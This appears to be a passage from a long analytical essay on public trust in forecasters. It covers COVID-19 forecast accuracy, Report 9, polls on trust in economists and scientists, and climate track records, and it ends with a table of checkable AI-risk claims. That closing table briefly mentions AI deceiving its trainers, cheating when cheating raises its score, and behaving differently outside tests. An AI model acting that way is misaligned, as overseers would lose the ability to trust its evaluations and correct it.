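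Many people also think economists are biased. In the same poll, 26% of Leave voters and 13% of Remain voters believed that economists based their comments on political affiliations. Only 31% of Leave voters thought the comments were based on verifiable data, against 58% of Remain voters. Suspected bias is another alternative to the feedback explanation, because someone who thinks a forecaster is dishonest may dismiss a good score as luck or manipulation. But it can't be the whole explanation, since most of the Americans in the experiment refused to copy economists who had nothing to gain by misleading them.

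Even there, politics mattered. Among young, highly educated Democrats, 40% would follow the experts on unemployment and 48% on inflation, compared with 12% and 18% of older, less educated Republicans. The gap on inflation is striking because inflation was low at the time and hardly a political issue. Political identity may therefore affect how competent people think experts are, as well as how honest.

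The distrust also extended beyond economics. Participants who would follow economists on at least one question were 12 percentage points more likely to say they would get a Covid-19 vaccine, after Agranov and colleagues controlled for politics, age and education. Economists' mistakes about recessions are no reason to refuse a vaccine, so this result suggests that some of the distrust is of experts in general, which better economic forecasts would do little to change.

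Political differences might still be larger where people can't check forecasts for themselves. Few Republicans or Democrats in YouGov's poll distrusted the National Weather Service. Visible feedback could be the reason, since people in the same town see the same rain whichever party they support. Another possible reason is that economic forecasts affect arguments about who should govern, and rain forecasts usually don't.

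## Epidemic forecasts: predictions that change what happens

Unlike a rain forecast, a frightening epidemic forecast can lead people to change the epidemic's course. They may stay at home, and their government may close schools or ban gatherings. Fewer people then catch the disease, and the forecaster looks mistaken.

This problem affects some epidemic predictions much more than others. A short-range forecast gives a figure such as next week's deaths, and official counts soon show how close it was. Other predictions are conditional projections, like the Bank of England's. If modellers assume no change in policy and the policy then changes, nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, so nobody can score the projection.

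### How accuracy fell with the horizon

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. The Hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which allow for every way policy and behaviour might change, but most models relied on assumptions about both.

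Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the weekly death forecasts of 28 models from April 2020 to October 2021. The forecasters gave ranges as well as single figures. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − *α*, the standard penalty is

Interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance of the outcome outside the range)

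Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% range of 100 to 200 deaths, so *α* is 0.2, and 230 people die. The score is 100 for the width of the range plus 10 × 30 for the miss, which makes 400. A wider range of 50 to 300 would have scored 250. Cramer and colleagues combined the scores for several ranges into one measure of error.

The baseline model predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the latest reported number. Nine of the other 27 models were no more accurate than the baseline. The ensemble, which combined the eligible forecasts each week, was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of three models did so only about a third of the time.

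On average, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their 20-week errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as their one-week errors. The largest part of that increase in error came from failing to allow for a rise in deaths. Even at short range, the models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking.

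The horizon matters so much because small differences in assumptions about transmission compound over time. Suppose two forecasters agree that each round of infection takes 6.5 days, but one thinks each infected person will infect 1.1 others and the other thinks 1.2. Their forecasts of new infections differ by about 10% after one week and 45% after four. After 20 weeks, the higher forecast is 6.5 times the lower. The Hub's errors grew more slowly, probably because real waves peak and decline.

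The models still had some value after the first week, even though their errors grew. Nineteen of them beat the baseline at four weeks, compared with only 11 at one week. The hurricane forecasts showed a similar pattern.

Forecasters also have to predict what people will do. In *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021) say that in nearly ten years of government-organized exercises, modellers had focused on the disease and given human reactions a secondary role, if any. No public data directly measure how many people comply with official advice. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani think the loss of trust in governments and health officials, which affected the course of the pandemic, may be among the hardest factors to model. An epidemic forecaster may therefore need to predict how much the public will trust forecasts.

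### What experts and lay people expected

The Hub's forecasters used models and submitted new forecasts each week, but experts who spoke to the media early in the pandemic often gave quick personal estimates. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, collected such estimates from 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK lay people in April 2020, nearly all between the 7th and 12th. Each person answered four questions about the situation at the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

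| Question | Median expert | Median lay person | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Lay people whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

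A well-calibrated person would, on average, have three of their four ranges contain the outcome. The experts averaged 1.8 and the lay people 0.5. Lay people in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7.

The median lay person thought the virus was much deadlier than it was and had infected far fewer people than it had. These errors partly cancelled out, so the public's estimates of deaths were almost as accurate as the experts'. But the typical lay estimate of infections was wrong by a factor of about 26, compared with about 3 for the experts.

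Only the death toll came from a direct count. Recchia and colleagues worked out the other three outcomes from death rates that Imperial College London had estimated in October 2020, so those three depended partly on a model. They recruited the experts through social media and defined an expert as any statistician, clinician, mathematical modeller, virologist or epidemiologist. Only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists. The results may not apply to the small groups who advised governments.

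Specialists made similar mistakes, though. On 16–17 March 2020, 18 American experts in modelling infectious disease forecast the number of reported US cases. Their combined 80% range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, but the count was 33,404. Their 80% range for US deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, contained the eventual figure of 379,705. The year-end forecast succeeded because it allowed for far more uncertainty than the forecast for less than a week ahead. Someone who checked only the first week's forecasts might have wrongly dismissed the warning about deaths that year.

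Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published predictions for the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% of those predictions were between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven best-case predictions were still too high. Some of the forecasts may have helped prompt the response that made them wrong, but we can't tell from the review's figures how often that happened.

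### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published the best-known projection of the pandemic in Britain. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) set out what the virus might do in Great Britain and the United States under different policies.

The team simulated individual people and used census and other data to place them in households, schools and workplaces. In the main version, they assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They then changed how often people met. For example, they assumed that half of the households required to quarantine would comply, and that members of those households would cut their contacts in the community by 75%.

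| Policy in Great Britain | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No control measures, and no change in people's behaviour | about 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: distancing the whole population, with other measures, for most of two years | 8,700 to 98,000 |

The range for suppression depends on which measures the government chose and how bad the epidemic had to be before those measures began. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

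The government advised people to isolate, quarantine and keep their distance on the day the report came out, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The University of Edinburgh's *Simulation model reveals new information on the spread of Covid-19* says that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory committee, used Report 9 to initiate the lockdown. By the end of the year, 75,346 people in the UK had died within 28 days of a positive test, about a seventh of the 510,000.

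That comparison can't show whether the projection was right, because the government did act. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that the 510,000 figure applied in the "(unlikely) absence" of both control measures and spontaneous changes in behaviour. Many people would have avoided crowded places without an order, so the figure did not describe what would have happened if the government had done nothing. The conditions needed to test it were unlikely to occur in any country.

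Suppose one listener thinks Report 9 was about right and another thinks it greatly exaggerated the danger. By Bayes' rule, the death toll should change the odds between them by this ratio:

P(75,346 deaths | lockdown, Report 9 about right) / P(75,346 deaths | lockdown, Report 9 exaggerated)

The first listener can say that the lockdown prevented most of the projected deaths, and the second can say that most of them would not have happened even without it. If both accounts make the actual toll about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and neither listener has a reason to change their mind. The toll lies within the range projected for suppression, but it doesn't confirm those projections, because they covered two years and assumed fixed rules for imposing and lifting the measures.

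*The coronavirus response*, a critique of the modelling, notes that Report 9 used a "without-and-with interventions" format. Readers see the benefit of a policy as the gap between two curves, at most one of which can match what happens.

Some of the assumptions were easier to check. Ferguson and colleagues put the death rate among infected people at 0.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Imperial's estimate for the UK that October was about 1.2%, so Report 9 was, if anything, too optimistic about the death rate. However, the later estimate came from the same institution, and a correct death rate does not show how many people would have caught the virus.

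*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) describes an independent run of Imperial's computer code with data available in March 2020. The University of Edinburgh says the results verified the original predictions. Such a test can show errors in the calculations or a poor fit to what happened under the lockdown, but not how many people would have died without it.

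### When a disaster doesn't happen

Report 9 is an example of a general problem with warnings that people can act on. Here is what the public would see in four simple cases, assuming that action works:

| | People act on the warning | People ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Few deaths | Many deaths |
| The danger was exaggerated | Few deaths | Few deaths |

When people act on a warning and prevent a disaster, the result looks the same as a false alarm. The tornado warnings discussed earlier are different, because sheltering in a basement doesn't stop the tornado, and an inspector can later check whether it touched down.

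When people act on a forecast, they can prevent what it predicted, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecaster deserves trust. An accurate forecaster whom everyone believes may have a less impressive record than an equally accurate one who is ignored, because the predicted disasters don't happen and the precautions seem unnecessary. Someone who exaggerates can also claim that every quiet year proves the warning worked. Warnings about AI would be hard to judge for the same reasons if governments acted on them.

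Reassurances are easier to test, because people who believe them take fewer precautions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared helped to delay the response in early 2020. Within weeks, the public could see that those claims were wrong. But if people take precautions despite a reassurance and those precautions keep them safe, the speaker may get credit for being right.

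Comparing places that acted differently can partly replace the missing test. Ferguson and colleagues point out that in the 1918 influenza pandemic, American cities that intervened early had lower death rates overall, although infections rebounded once the cities lifted the controls. In 2020 such comparisons were harder because many countries introduced several measures at once. Countries also differ in age, crowding and how early the virus arrived, so researchers have to make assumptions about what would have happened without those differences.

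### The estimate of avoidable deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, lacked the same evidence when it judged the decisions of March 2020. In November 2025 it concluded that the government should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier. According to its announcement, "modelling shows" that this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates that modelling to 2021. The figure matches an estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% range for the lower number is 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown might have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. According to the same study,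 it could also have led to a larger second wave, which these figures leave out because they only count deaths to 1 July.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses another model and puts the reduction at about 34,000 deaths in England by 1 June, with 74% fewer confirmed cases. It also estimates that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. Its results differ from the previous model's partly because it moved the voluntary measures forward by a week as well as the lockdown.

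The effect of an earlier lockdown also depends heavily on how fast the virus was spreading. If infections double every *d* days before a lockdown, and later infections and deaths are proportional to the number infected when it starts, then acting a week earlier divides the total by 2^(7/*d*). A fall of 47%, as in the 23,000 estimate, corresponds to doubling about every 7.6 days, and a fall of 74% to doubling about every 3.6 days. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a modest difference in the assumed growth rate can change the estimate by thousands of deaths.

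GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the wording, because the announcement gives a single figure with no range, although the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* uses the more careful phrase "the evidence suggests". GB News adds that the modelling came from Ferguson's team, so it isn't independent support for the people who gave the original warning.

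However, the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved few lives is also about a March 2020 that didn't happen, so it depends on a model too, even if that model is unstated. In both published models, acting earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave, but the size of the reduction differs. This is better evidence for the Inquiry's general conclusion than for its exact number.

### Who trusted the models

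For *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, McCabe and Donnelly (2023) surveyed 504 online panel members, selected to resemble the UK population, in July 2021. Only 27% said they had known before the pandemic that epidemic models informed health policy, compared with 74% during it.

Their average rating of how reliable the models were for that purpose rose from 6.3 to 6.9 out of 10. Over the same period, the share with no trust in government public health advice rose from 10% to 25%. Many respondents explained that they trusted the scientists but not the politicians.

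The rise in the models' ratings does not show that people had checked the forecasts. McCabe and Donnelly found that people who knew about the use of models in policy rated them as more reliable, but they could have known this without knowing how accurate the models had been. The "before" figures also depend on memory, because respondents answered both sets of questions in the summer of 2021.

Forecasters often have to revise their figures as evidence arrives, and the survey suggests that they can do so without losing trust. Of the panel, 44% said they trust government advice more when it changes because of new scientific evidence, 13% said they trust it less, and 42% said it makes no difference. But people who approve of such changes in general may react differently to actual ones. One person whose trust had fallen from high to none blamed the government for repeatedly changing its advice.

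Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans to test how people react to admissions of uncertainty, partisan criticism and reversed projections. According to Recchia and colleagues, communicators who play down uncertainty may protect trust for a while, but may reduce trust in science if a confident prediction fails. Errors similarly hurt the confident advisers and witnesses in the earlier experiments.

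Some people who used the forecasts at work lost faith in them. *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (Crouch, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 staff of state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Inaccurate and inconsistent predictions during the pandemic had left a general scepticism about models that continued afterwards. One official thought policymakers were right not to trust the forecasts much, because "they're still not very good". Rural staff also doubted the models because small counties have too few cases for reliable predictions. The interviews cover only nine departments, but these doubts are reasonable given how many models in the Forecast Hub failed to beat a simple baseline.

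A broader study asked what gave people involved in policy confidence in a forecast. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people and interviewed 13. The main survey findings cover respondents who had taken part in discussions of Covid-19 policy, directly or by providing evidence. Here are the shares who chose three of the reasons for confidence:

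| Income level of country | Respondents | Knew the modellers' earlier work | Had direct contact with the modellers | Forecast stated its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 76% | 68% | 72% |
| Upper-middle | 12 | 75% | 92% | 83% |
| Lower-middle | 35 | 63% | 54% | 34% |
| Low | 13 | 62% | 46% | 23% |

The track record of earlier forecasts mattered to 60% of respondents in lower-middle-income countries and 38% in low-income ones. It was not among the leading reasons in richer countries. Knowing someone's earlier work may mean knowing how their forecasts turned out, or only having read their papers. The groups are small. Christen and colleagues also recruited many respondents through professional networks, so people who already knew modellers were probably overrepresented.

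Sixty-five percent of respondents said modellers had given them the projected effect of an intervention, more than mentioned any other figure. This is a conditional projection, so officials could check the modellers' assumptions and short-range forecasts, but beyond that they had to rely on what they knew of the modellers.

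## Whether feedback speed explains who is trusted

Weather, economic and epidemic forecasters differ in many ways besides how soon people can check their forecasts, so comparing only those three fields can't show whether feedback creates trust. Comparing more professions is a better test of step 1 of the argument, that the public trusts forecasters more when their forecasts are checked quickly and visibly. If this is right, people should most trust the professions whose claims they can soon check for themselves.

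In June 2026 YouGov asked people in Britain whether they trusted various experts to talk about their own fields. The percentages below come from YouGov's *The Remain/Leave divide in trust levels is still present*. The other two columns are rough judgements of how soon and how easily a non-expert could check what each group says.

| Profession | People who trust them | How soon their claims resolve | Whether lay people see the outcome |
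|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 86% | Hours to weeks | Partly (patients know if they recover, but not always why) |
| Doctors | 83% | Days to years | Partly, for the same reason |
| Historians | 77% | Rarely, as they make few forecasts | No |
| Scientists | 76% | Days to decades | Seldom |
| Weather forecasters | 62% | About a day | Yes |
| Sports commentators | 45% | Hours to a week | Yes |
| Economists | 37% | Months | Only the large errors |
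| Politicians | 4% | Months to years | Sometimes |

The 25-point gap between weather forecasters and economists fits step 1, but most of the ranking does not. Weather forecasters and sports commentators face the quickest and most visible checks of the eight groups, yet they come fifth and sixth. Historians, who rarely forecast anything, are 15 points ahead of weather forecasters.

The commentators' low score is fairly easy to explain. Anyone who watches the match can see whether a prediction was right, and quick checks should lower trust in someone who is often wrong. Also, only 23% of people actively distrust commentators, compared with 34% for economists.

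Historians are a bigger problem for step 1. If checks help people tell good forecasters from bad ones, a forecaster with a good public record should be trusted more than someone with no record. But people may have had different tasks in mind for each profession. It may be easier to establish what happened in the past than to predict the weather, which would be a sensible reason to trust historians more. Daily checks also expose every bad weather forecast, while usually only other historians notice a historian's mistakes. YouGov asked about expertise in general, not about forecasts, so its ranking is only a loose test.

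### Forty-five kinds of scientist

A survey of Americans allows a closer comparison, within science. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 people to rate four types of scientist each, chosen at random, on scales from 1 to 7. Here are some of the average ratings:

| Type of scientist | Trust | Competence | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
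| Astronomer | 5.36 | 6.14 | 5.54 |
| Seismologist | 5.23 | 6.02 | 5.58 |
| Palaeontologist | 5.19 | 5.95 | 5.56 |
| Climatologist | 5.04 | 5.77 | 5.44 |
| Meteorologist | 4.85 | 5.66 | 5.33 |
| Economist | 4.28 | 5.70 | 4.68 |
| Political scientist | 3.71 | 5.26 | 4.30 |

Meteorologists came 41st out of 45 for trust. They ranked below palaeontologists, who study the distant past, seismologists, who can't say when the next big earthquake will strike, and climatologists, whose main forecasts are for decades ahead. The differences are small, and the participants leaned slightly liberal, which probably helped the climatologists, but step 1 implies that meteorologists should be near the top.

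The ratings also cast doubt on the British poll's best evidence for step 1, which is that people trust weather forecasters more than economists. If people trusted meteorologists more because they had seen them make better forecasts, they would presumably also rate them as more competent. But they rated the two professions about equally competent, and rated economists much lower on morality, which covered qualities such as fairness.

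Across all 45 types, trust was more strongly associated with perceived morality than with perceived competence. With the other ratings held constant, trust was 0.44 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the morality rating, and 0.19 higher for each standard deviation increase in the competence rating. These are only correlations, and people may see a profession as moral because they already trust it.

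Participants also didn't always give more influence to the professions they said they trusted more. They imagined an unnamed problem affecting everyone in the country and divided 100 points of influence over the decision among one type of scientist, politicians, citizens and others. On average, they gave economists 24 points and meteorologists 20, although they said they trusted economists less. They probably thought an economist's knowledge was more likely to be relevant.

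### Nine years of change

When YouGov asked the same question in 2017, 25% of people trusted economists and 51% trusted weather forecasters (Smith 2017, *Leave voters are less likely to trust any experts*). By 2026, trust had risen 12 points for economists and 11 points for weather forecasters. Neither profession's forecasts resolve any sooner than they did in 2017, so feedback speed can't explain either rise.

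More accurate forecasts might explain part of the rise in trust in weather forecasters, but they hardly explain the rise for economists, who badly underestimated the inflation of 2021–23. Trust in economists may have fallen then and recovered later, but we can't tell from only two polls. It may also have been unusually low in 2017, soon after economists warned about leaving the European Union.

The rise also differed by party. YouGov found that trust in economists was 11 to 18 points higher among people who voted Labour, Conservative or Liberal Democrat in 2024 than among the same parties' 2015 voters in the earlier poll. Among supporters of Reform UK, it was four points higher than among 2015 voters for UKIP, an earlier anti-EU party, and that difference could be due to chance. All these voters had lived through the same inflation and the same forecasts of it.

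### Politics, motives and personal contact

Politics is therefore an obvious rival explanation. In 2017 Leave voters were less likely than Remain voters to trust every type of expert on YouGov's list, and large gaps remained in 2026:

| | Remain voters | Leave voters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists | 85% | 68% | 17 |
| Trust weather forecasters | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Trust economists | 48% | 26% | 22 |
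| Trust civil servants | 37% | 18% | 19 |

Remain voters trust weather forecasters more than economists by 18 points, and Leave voters do so by 30. These loyalties may explain why the difference is larger among Leave voters, but not why it exists in both groups.

Other political divisions might explain the rest. *Don't Tell Me What I Don't Want to Hear!* (2022), a Norwegian study, found that people trusted both economists and climate scientists less than natural scientists in less politicized fields. People with left-wing economic views had less trust in economists, and people who favoured economic growth had less trust in climate scientists. Ideology accounted for the lower trust in both groups of experts, even though economists get their results within months and climate scientists wait decades.

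Trust can also fall when people see science as political, which is a bigger problem for economists than for weather forecasters. In an experiment reported in *The impact of politicized and costly climate policies on trust*, people trusted scientific information about the climate less when the researchers associated climate policy with a political party, whichever party it was.

However, people may distrust economists for reasons besides politics. *Public perception of scientists*, an American experiment, tested how a scientist's field, party and other characteristics affected trust. Participants rated natural scientists 3 to 11 percentage points more trustworthy than economists. When they judged scientists on their qualifications, party mattered less and field mattered more.

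People may also distrust experts whose motives they doubt or whose values they don't share. The morality ratings fit this explanation. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) describes research by James Druckman and colleagues that also fits it. They found that people from groups sceptical of science put more trust in scientists who resemble them. Women, for example, trusted female scientists more than male ones, although a scientist's sex doesn't affect how soon anyone can check the results.

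But the experiment by Agranov and colleagues showed that doubts about motives can't explain everything. Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, reviews research on what makes people trust scientists. Some studies find that competence matters most, while others point to goodwill, objectivity or openness.

Feedback might also affect what people think of an expert's motives. If a finance ministry's growth forecasts are too high year after year, voters may conclude that the ministry is flattering the government. Bad results would then lower trust partly by making the ministry seem dishonest, and controlling for perceived dishonesty in a survey would hide part of the effect of feedback.

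A third possibility is that people trust experts they have met. In 2017, 5% trusted politicians in general, but 20% trusted their own member of parliament. In 2026, however, more people trusted doctors in general (83%) than trusted their own family doctor (76%). Few people know a historian. Personal contact may help a profession with a bad reputation, but it doesn't explain the ranking.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole table. Unlike feedback speed, politics and perceived motives can explain why trust differs between people who see the same results. According to Pearson, the share of Republicans and Republican-leaning Americans with confidence in scientists fell from 85% in 2020 to 65% in 2025, while among Democrats it fell only from 91% to 90%. A slowdown in feedback would have affected both parties.

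### Climate scientists and the decades-long wait

Someone who makes a climate forecast may be retired or dead before the outcome is known. If slow feedback reduces trust in forecasters, people should trust climate scientists less than other scientists. They do, but only slightly. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 69,534 people in 68 countries and found that average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.50 for climate scientists and 3.62 for scientists in general.

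Even this small gap may come partly from how trust was measured. The score for scientists in general averaged answers to 12 questions about qualities such as honesty and expertise, while the score for climate scientists came from a single question about trust. That single score was lower than the scores scientists in general received for expertise and honesty, but higher than the one they received for openness.

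Climate forecasts look equally far ahead in every country, but the gap between trust in climate scientists and trust in scientists in general varies. People trusted climate scientists less than scientists in general in 43 countries and more in six, with no clear difference in the other 19. China had an unusually large gap in favour of climate scientists, which Ghasemi and colleagues suggest reflects public support for national climate policy. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had an unusually large gap against them, and people there may fear that international climate projects will take the country's resources and give little back.

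Right-leaning people tended to have a larger gap in trust, although the pattern was reversed in 16 countries. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* describes a separate 26-country study in which the left–right divide was largest in wealthier democracies and English-speaking countries. Slow feedback might make such divisions worse, since people who can't check a claim may rely on their politics instead, as step 2 of the argument supposes. But economists are politically divisive too, and their forecasts can be checked much sooner.

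Climate scientists now have a track record. The first computer forecasts of global temperature date from the 1970s, so there has been time to check them. *Questionnaire*, a set of messages written for an experiment on trust, summarizes a review of 17 forecasts made between 1970 and 2001. All 17 got the direction of change right, and most got the amount about right.

The summary calls the other forecasts "slightly too high or too low", by up to 0.1°C per decade. The world warmed by about 0.9°C between 1970 and 2019, or 0.18°C per decade, according to the same summary, so "slightly" is a generous description of the largest errors, which were more than half the actual rate of warming. The 17 forecasts are also weaker evidence than 17 independent forecasts would be, because they cover overlapping periods on a single planet.

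Most of the errors came from wrong assumptions about pollution. Some forecasts from the 1980s were too warm because their makers didn't foresee the success of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that cut the use of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer and warm the planet. When researchers put the actual pollution levels into the old models, the results closely matched the observed temperatures. Researchers can check a conditional projection this way even after people have acted and changed the outcome. The method works for the climate because scientists can measure the gases, but the modellers behind Report 9 had no comparable record of how people would have behaved without a lockdown.

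Most people have probably never seen these results, and showing them might raise trust. *Preregistration*, published on 15 April 2026, sets out plans for a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many messages at once. Under the plan, each participant in the United States reads either one of 20 messages about climate scientists or a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of neckties, and then rates climate scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness. The researchers had collected no data when they registered the plan, and they do not appear to have published results since.

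Only one of the 20 messages, the summary of the 17 forecasts, shows people a track record. Another describes how scientists forecast floods, wildfires and winter storms, but gives no scores. A third argues that insurers' reliance on climate projections is a sign of accuracy, because insurers lose money if the projections are wrong. If the track-record message works, it will show that people respond to good news about accuracy. It can't show whether speed matters, because no message shows a similar record that built up faster. It also can't show whether trust follows accuracy, because no message shows a bad record.

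Earlier experiments suggest that any effect will be small. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,545 Americans, some of whom read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. Reading it raised ratings of the skill of scientists who accept human-caused climate change by about 2 points out of 100, and hardly changed how biased people thought those scientists were. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

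When forecasters have no track record, people may look at how many experts agree. Orchinik and colleagues asked participants to imagine different levels of agreement among scientists on human-caused climate change. Their results imply that when agreement rises from 50% to 97%, people rate the agreeing scientists about 7 points higher for skill, but also about 5 points higher for bias. People can read agreement as a sign of either knowledge or groupthink, so it is an imperfect substitute for a track record.

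### Why AI scientists rank below climate scientists

Americans rate AI scientists lower overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares perceptions of the three groups' credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society, using a nationally representative panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025.

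Political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less than it predicted views of the other two groups, so politics is a weak explanation. Lack of familiarity doesn't seem to be the reason either. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that ratings did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life, though a single year may be too short to tell.

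The result could fit the feedback claim or count against it. People who use a chatbot can often see within seconds whether its answer helps them, much faster feedback than climate scientists can offer. But the consequences that worry people may take years to appear. The survey also measured opinions of scientists, not of their forecasts. Someone may think poorly of AI scientists because they believe the warnings about AI, some of which come from AI scientists. The low ratings therefore don't show whether the public trusts the warnings or the reassurances.

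### A proper test

Surveys like these can't separate feedback from everything else that distinguishes a nurse from an economist. An experiment could do so by showing people scored records at random. For example, participants could follow an unnamed forecaster who makes 20 yes-or-no forecasts over 20 days. The researchers would vary three things independently:

- **Accuracy.** Half the participants follow a good forecaster and half follow a poor one.
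- **Speed.** Half get each result the next day, and half get all 20 results on the last day.
- **Visibility.** Half see each outcome beside the forecast, and half get only a final Brier score.

On the last day, participants would rate the forecaster and then decide, with money at stake, how far to follow a new forecast. By then, everyone would have information about the same number of forecasts. If those who got their results daily trusted the good forecaster more, speed would matter in itself. Otherwise, speed would matter only because it normally produces a longer record. A second experiment could test the effect of a longer record by giving some people 20 results and others two.

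If step 1 is right as stated, quick and visible results should raise average trust. If checking forecasts against results only helps people tell good forecasters from poor ones, it should raise trust in the good ones and lower it in the poor ones, perhaps with no change in the average. A study that showed people only good records could not distinguish these two possibilities, because trust should rise in both cases.

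The experiment would have to be large if the effects were as small as those of climate messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of speed on average trust, with a test that would wrongly find one 5% of the time, the number of participants is roughly

*N* ≈ 31 × (standard deviation of the ratings / size of the effect)²

If ratings out of 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 4,900 people. To test whether faster feedback widens the gap in trust between the good and the poor forecaster by 2 points, the researchers would need four times as many, nearly 20,000. They might need far fewer, because seeing results can have a much larger effect than reading a paragraph, as it did in the photograph experiments.

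A weather service could run a similar test outside the laboratory. It could text some households every morning to say whether the previous night's frost forecast was right, send others the same results once a year, and send the rest nothing. Frost would be a safer subject than tornadoes, because people who learned how many tornado warnings are false alarms might stop taking shelter.

### How much of step 1 survives

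Step 1 is too strong as a general rule about whom people trust. It fits the gap in trust between weather forecasters and economists, but that gap has other plausible causes. The rule fails for historians, for American meteorologists and for the changes since 2017. Climate scientists get some of the slowest feedback of any profession, but they are only slightly less trusted than other scientists.

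The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that trust depends more on a forecaster's accuracy when people see the results without having to look for them and have something to lose by following bad advice. The photograph and road-salting experiments support this directly. The tornado surveys are consistent with it, since few respondents knew the local record. The evidence that visible results affect trust is stronger than the evidence that fast results do. Speed may matter mainly because a forecaster who gets results sooner can build a longer record.

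The narrower claim also suits the argument about AI better, because it concerns how well trust matches accuracy. If it is right, a fast public record would raise trust in the AI forecasters who turned out to be accurate and lower trust in the others, whether they had warned or reassured.

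## Which AI risk claims can be checked, and how AI forecasts have done

AI forecasters can build a public record only from predictions that resolve. A warning about AI usually combines several predictions that resolve at different times. Someone may expect AI systems to match human researchers soon, to deceive the people who train them, to cause a disaster, and in the end to kill everyone. Here are four kinds of claim, in order of how soon anyone can check them:

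| Kind of claim | Example | When it resolves | What makes checking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability milestone | AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Months to years | Vague terms, and tests that become too easy |
| Misbehaviour | AI agents will cheat if cheating raises their score | Now, in tests | A system may behave differently outside the test |
| Large-scale harm | AI will cause the deaths of 10% of humanity within five years | Years to decades | Such events are rare, precautions may prevent them, and people may dispute the cause |
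| Extinction | AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 | Never, if it happens | Nobody would be left to score the forecast |

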